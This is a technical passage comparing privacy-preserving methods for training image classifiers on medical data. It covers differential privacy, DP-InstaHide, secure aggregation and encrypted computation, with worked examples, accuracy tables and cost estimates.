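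## What do methods with guarantees cost instead?

Differential privacy lowers accuracy, and cryptography adds computing time and communication. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from scratch with differential privacy are still about 8 points less accurate than those trained with InstaHide, even at a weak privacy setting. The gap disappears if training starts from a network already trained on public photographs, but this pretraining helps less with medical images. Classifying a small image under encryption takes seconds, while training a deep network entirely under encryption would take years by a rough estimate.

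### Training with differential privacy

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, describe how it changes ordinary training. At every step, whoever trains the network does the following:

1. They pick a random batch of images.
2. They compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each image in the batch.
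3. They shorten any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, which is called clipping. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. They add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divide by the batch size $B$.
5. They update the weights and add the step's privacy loss to a running total. Training stops when the total reaches a budget set in advance.

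In symbols, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \left( \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \frac{\sigma C}{B}\, \xi \right),$$

where $\xi$ is a list of independent random numbers with standard deviation 1. After clipping, one X-ray can change the sum by at most $C$, however unusual it is. The noise is in proportion to $C$, so it can mask that change.

The resulting guarantee has a second parameter, $\delta$, besides the $\varepsilon$ defined earlier:

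$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

$\delta$ allows for rare failures and should be well below $1/n$ for $n$ images. At $\delta = 1/n$, a hospital could publish one of its $n$ X-rays at random and still meet the definition.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular X-ray was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, seeing the trained model can multiply the odds that it was by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the odds rise to at most 2.7 to 1, so the attacker can be at most 73 per cent sure. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is 2,981 to 1, or 99.97 per cent, which barely constrains the attacker. These limits hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other image in the dataset, and real attackers usually fall well short of them.

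The guarantee normally protects a single image rather than all of a patient's images. CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. For a patient with four X-rays, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per image becomes an $\varepsilon$ of 4 for the patient.

The simplest way to count the total privacy loss is to add up the $\varepsilon$ of every step. Random batches reduce this loss because most steps don't involve a given patient. If each image enters a batch with probability $q$, the loss from a step falls from $\varepsilon$ to $\ln(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$. For 1,000 X-rays in batches of about 10, a loss of 1 per step falls to 0.017, and 1,000 steps add up to 17. Programs called privacy accountants calculate much tighter totals. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) warn that a better accountant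 can make a result look like progress even if the training is identical. De and colleagues left out the privacy lost by trying many settings on the same data.

Accuracy falls mainly because DP-SGD adds noise to every entry of the gradient. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise vector has a length of about $3{,}300\,\sigma C$. A batch of 4,096 images can contribute a signal of length at most $4{,}096\,C$, and only if all its gradients point the same way. Many researchers therefore expected large networks to do badly with DP-SGD.

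### Does InstaHide's accuracy advantage still stand?

InstaHide (2020) compares its 91.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 72.0 per cent for DP-SGD. It takes the DP-SGD figure from a 2019 paper and gives no $\varepsilon$ for it. The DP-SGD network had also been trained first on a labelled public dataset.

De and colleagues showed that large networks can do well after all. They dropped batch normalisation, which combines information from different images and so makes it impossible to limit the influence of any one image. They used very large batches, which dilute the noise. They also averaged each image's gradient over several shifted or flipped copies before clipping, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Together, these changes gave 81.4 per cent accuracy when training from scratch at $\varepsilon = 8$, and Klause and colleagues soon reached 82.5 per cent by adding a technique of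 their own.

Better starting points for training improved accuracy at stricter privacy settings. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) first trained a network only on synthetic images generated by random processes, which raised the best accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ from 60.6 to 72.3 per cent. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for De and colleagues.

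| Training | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=4$ | $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, De and colleagues | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| From scratch, Klause and colleagues | – | – | – | 82.5 |
| Synthetic images first | 72.3 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet first, De and colleagues | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet first, Bu and colleagues | 96.7 | – | – | – |

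When networks are trained from scratch, InstaHide is still more accurate than differentially private training. With $k = 4$ it reached 90 to 91 per cent, about 8 points more than the best result at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 18 more than the best at $\varepsilon = 1$, though these gaps are approximate because the networks differ. Recent work hasn't closed them. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 64.4, 71.1 and 72.8 per cent at three privacy budgets, compared with 55.2, 60.8 and 68.5 for ordinary DP-SGD.

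InstaHide no longer has an accuracy advantage over DP-SGD under the terms of the 2020 comparison, which allowed DP-SGD a labelled public dataset. With ImageNet as that dataset, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$ is more accurate than InstaHide and about as accurate as the undefended network in the InstaHide paper. The recommended version of InstaHide also uses public images, so allowing them for DP-SGD isn't unfair.

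One result from July 2026 would change the comparison for networks trained from scratch if its privacy proof were sound. In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report 83.0 per cent accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 88.2 per cent at $\varepsilon = 4$. They treat the labels as public and protect only the images, by randomising the network's output probabilities instead of its gradients. Their proof relies on the claim that the gradient calculation uses only these randomised outputs, not the images.

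That claim is false, because a weight's gradient is the error multiplied by the input. If the randomness changes the error from −0.4 to −0.7 for the three-pixel image from the beginning, with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the weight gradients become −0.14, −0.63 and −0.35, and dividing them by −0.7 still returns the pixels exactly. The accuracy figures may well be right, but the proof doesn't support the $\varepsilon$ attached to them. Mokhtari and colleagues note that such proofs are notoriously easy to get wrong, and their public leaderboard lists every result as unverified until someone has checked it.

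### Medical images are harder

CIFAR-10 makes any method that can use public photographs look better than it is, because ImageNet and the web contain many similar pictures of cats and trucks. Mokhtari and colleagues found that a large model trained on captioned web images could classify CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without seeing any of its training images, which amounts to $\varepsilon = 0$. The same model had an AUC of 0.59 on CheXpert's X-rays and 0.51, which is close to guessing, on EyePACS's retina photographs.

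Training helped, but privacy reduced performance considerably on the smaller EyePACS collection. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached an AUC of 0.69 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.81 at $\varepsilon = 8$, compared with 0.84 for the same network without privacy. The best non-private model, built by other researchers, reached 0.95. Several techniques that De and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 had mixed effects on the medical images.

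The result for CheXpert is more encouraging. Without public data, a small network on top of hand-designed image filters reached 0.78 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.80 at $\varepsilon = 8$. NeuraCrypt, the secret-network encoding, reached 0.79. The two experiments used different classifiers, but the similar scores are no evidence that accepting NeuraCrypt's weaker protection improves accuracy much on X-rays.

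Public data helps most when it resembles the private data. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) tested this by pretraining on upright CIFAR-10 images and then training privately on rotated ones. As the rotation angle grew, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 91 to 37 per cent. The same paper found that DP-SGD hurts performance more on unusual examples, even within a class, because a few images can't produce a signal that stands out from the noise. A hospital's model might therefore have good average accuracy and still miss a rare form of pneumonia.

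For chest X-rays, suitable public data exists. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), which mixes datasets rather than pixels, used the private images to choose how much to weight each public source in pretraining, and protected that choice with differential privacy as well. With public X-rays from CheXpert, this raised the average AUC over 14 diagnoses in the NIH chest X-ray collection by 0.037 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.029 at $\varepsilon = 5$, compared with weighting all the sources equally.

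### DP-InstaHide: noise instead of a mask

Borgnia and colleagues kept InstaHide's mixing but replaced the sign mask with noise that has a provable effect. DP-InstaHide averages $k$ images with equal weights and adds random Laplace noise to every pixel value:

$$z = \frac{1}{k}(x_1 + \dots + x_k) + \eta .$$

Each image has a weight of $1/k$, so exchanging one image for another moves the average by at most $1/k$ of the largest possible difference between two images. The less the average can move, the less noise is needed to hide the move. Measure the noise scale $\sigma$ in units of that largest difference, and suppose the hospital makes $T$ encodings from $n$ images. The theorem then gives

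$$\varepsilon = T \max\{A, B\} \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}, \qquad A = \ln\left(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}\, e^{1/(k\sigma)}\right),$$

where $B$ is a similar expression that is smaller than $A$ when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Borgnia and colleagues conclude that mixing $k$ images makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger.

So $k$ has a proved effect on privacy here, unlike in InstaHide. The factor of $k$ holds for the simple bound $T/(k\sigma)$, but not always for the exact expression. The table shows the exact $\varepsilon$ for 50,000 encodings of 50,000 images.

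| $k$ | $\varepsilon$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon$ with $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,250 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 294 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 45 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 26 | 1.09 |
| Limit for large $k$ | 10 | 1.00 |

Mixing greatly improves the guarantee when the noise is weak, but the guarantee remains poor. With strong noise, mixing makes little difference because each image has only $1/k$ of the influence on each encoding but appears in $k$ times as many encodings, and the two effects nearly cancel.

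A meaningful guarantee also requires far more noise than a classifier could tolerate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so two images can differ by up to 3,072 in total. A $\sigma$ of 0.1 therefore means adding noise with a scale of about 307 to every value. Borgnia and colleagues used scales of at most 32/255, or about 0.13. At 16/255 and $k = 4$, under the theorem, a single encoding could multiply an attacker's odds by about $e^{12{,}000}$, which is no protection. The theorem covers only the noisy images, not their mixed labels, which could reveal that a hospital had a patient with a rare disease.

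Borgnia and colleagues were less concerned with privacy than with resisting data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered training images to make the network misclassify a chosen picture. If no single image can influence the network much, a few planted ones can't either. When $\delta = 0$ and the attacker plants $l$ images, an earlier theorem shows that they can't reduce their expected cost, which measures how far the network is from doing what they want, below $e^{-l\varepsilon}$ times its original value. With five images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they can reduce it by at most 39 per cent.

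In their tests, mixing resisted poisoning without any noise. Averaging four images cut one strong attack's success rate to 5 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for training with noisy gradients. The noisy-gradient training clipped the gradient of the whole batch instead of each image's gradient, so it was not true DP-SGD. When the attacker adapted to the mixing, the success rate rose to 55 per cent. Combining noise of scale 16/255 with another form of augmentation stopped the adapted attack completely.

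Mixing also did not reduce accuracy in these tests. When an attacker had marked a tenth of one class with a hidden trigger, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.4 per cent with two-image mixing and 94.3 without it. Borgnia and colleagues give the accuracy for training with added noise only in graphs. They also found that the theorem predicted surprisingly well which combinations of $k$ and noise would resist poisoning, so it may be a useful guide even where its guarantee is empty.

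### Secure aggregation hides the parts but not the sum

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' gradients without seeing any one of them. In a common design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose one gradient entry is 2 at hospital A, 5 at B and −1 at C. The secrets are 40 for A and B, −13 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. The hospitals then send

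$$2 + 40 - 13 = 29, \qquad 5 - 40 + 8 = -27, \qquad -1 + 13 - 8 = 4 .$$

The secrets cancel in the sum, leaving the correct total of 6. Real systems use random numbers modulo a large number, so each message alone reveals nothing. They also use secret sharing, so that if a hospital loses its connection, the others can still remove its secrets.

Secure aggregation doesn't change the model's accuracy, apart from rounding. But Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the server can still run gradient inversion on the sum of the gradients, which is the gradient of a larger batch. If three hospitals each use about ten images, the server sees the gradient of a batch of about 30, which is small enough for the attacks described earlier, especially if the server alters the model. Secure aggregation prevents the server from telling which hospital an image came from, unless the image itself identifies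 the hospital.

A small group gets less protection than a large one. Each hospital receives the updated model, so it can work out the summed gradient from the change in the weights and subtract its own part. With two hospitals, each learns the other's exact gradient. With three, two can cooperate to work out the third's. The method was designed for thousands of phones, where an attacker would need to control nearly all of them to do the same.

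### Computing on encrypted data

Encrypted inference and encrypted training are very different tasks. In encrypted inference, a client encrypts an image, a server runs a trained network on it, and only the client can decrypt the answer. The main difficulty is that practical schemes support only addition and multiplication, so the server must replace $\max(0, z)$, which most networks use at every layer, with a polynomial approximation. Each multiplication also adds error to the ciphertext, so the server must regularly refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

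Speed has improved greatly. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) report in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* that classifying one CIFAR-10 image with ResNet-20, a small network, took 2,271 seconds in 2022 and 255 seconds in 2023. Processing images together is much more efficient. In 2024, batches of 512 took 15.8 seconds per image and used 370 gigabytes of memory, which Njungle and colleagues reduced to 8.86 seconds and 99 gigabytes in April 2026. The whole batch still takes an hour and a quarter, so the lower average is little help to a doctor with a single X-ray.

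*PRICE* (Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, October 2026) encrypts only the input to the network's last layer, which needs only additions and multiplications. A trusted computer, such as one inside the hospital, runs all the earlier layers on the plain image. Nguyen and colleagues found that encrypted accuracy matched plain accuracy on five datasets, including ImageNet. The arrangement is sensible for a hospital that wants to hide its patients' images from a cloud provider, but it doesn't show that a whole deep network can run quickly under encryption. Nguyen and colleagues cite 56 seconds per image for an earlier system that ran an entire ResNet-50 under encryption on ImageNet.

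Training is far more demanding. A search found no measurements of the time or computation needed to train a deep image network entirely on encrypted data, and Njungle and colleagues say that training needs efficient batches to be practical. At the speed they report, one pass of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images through the network would take roughly 443,000 seconds, or about five days. InstaHide trained for 200 epochs, and that many encrypted passes would take about 2.8 years. Computing the gradients typically takes about twice as much work as the forward passes, which would bring the total to more than eight years.

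This estimate is probably too low for the same hardware, because the weights would be encrypted after the first update, and multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. By the same calculation, a hospital with 1,000 images of this size would need about two months. X-rays at 224 by 224 pixels have 49 times as many pixels.

Encrypting only the updates in federated learning takes much less computation, because adding up ciphertexts needs no bootstrapping or polynomial approximations. The main drawback is larger messages. Amin, Hasan and colleagues reduced their size in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025), which simulated three clients with images of lung tissue. Each client encrypts a summary of 768 numbers from a vision transformer instead of gradients.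 This took 326 kilobytes per round, a thirtieth of what encrypted gradients would need. However, accuracy was 96.1 per cent without encryption and 90.0 with it, a loss that simply adding encrypted gradients wouldn't cause.

Multiparty computation replaces slow arithmetic with communication, because every multiplication takes extra messages. If two parties hold shares of two secret numbers, $a = a_1 + a_2$ and $b = b_1 + b_2$, the product is

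$$ab = a_1 b_1 + a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1 + a_2 b_2 ,$$

and each of the two middle terms combines numbers held by different parties. They have to exchange disguised values to compute them. Comparisons such as $\max(0, z)$ take further rounds. Nguyen and colleagues describe SecureNN, a protocol in which three parties can train a convolutional network as well as run one, but they regard the volume of messages as a serious obstacle for deep networks. The parties also have to be organisations that won't share their pieces with one another, which may be easier for three hospitals to arrange than for a phone user and a single cloud company.

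### Which attackers does each method stop?

The table compares the methods against an attacker who holds the data that hospitals send out for training, one who sees the messages during training, and one who has only the finished model. A dash means the hospitals send out no training data.

| Method | Data sent out | Gradients | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, server adds the noise | – | Not protected | Protected |
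| DP-SGD, each hospital adds the noise | – | Protected | Protected |
| DP-InstaHide, with enough noise | Images protected | Images protected | Images protected |
| Secure aggregation | – | Only the sum is visible | Not protected |
| Encrypted updates | – | Protected from the server | Not protected |
| Training on encrypted data | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Multiparty computation | Protected unless parties collude | Protected unless parties collude | Not protected |

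For differential privacy, "protected" means protected to the extent that $\varepsilon$ allows. The DP-SGD guarantee covers every intermediate model and the final one, so it also limits what a curious hospital can learn from the models it receives. If the hospitals clip their gradients and add the noise themselves, the guarantee also holds against a server that sends out altered weights, because clipping limits each image's influence whatever the weights are.

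Cryptography leaves the finished model exposed because its purpose is to deliver exactly the model that ordinary training would have produced.

Hospitals can combine secure aggregation with differential privacy to protect both the gradients and the model without adding the full noise three times. If each of three hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C/\sqrt{3}$, the variances add, so the sum has noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, the same as if a trusted server had added it. The server sees only that noisy sum. Accuracy therefore matches that of the more accurate, server-side version of DP-SGD. But if two hospitals collude with the server by revealing the noise they added, only 58 per cent of the intended noise is left to protect the third hospital's patients.
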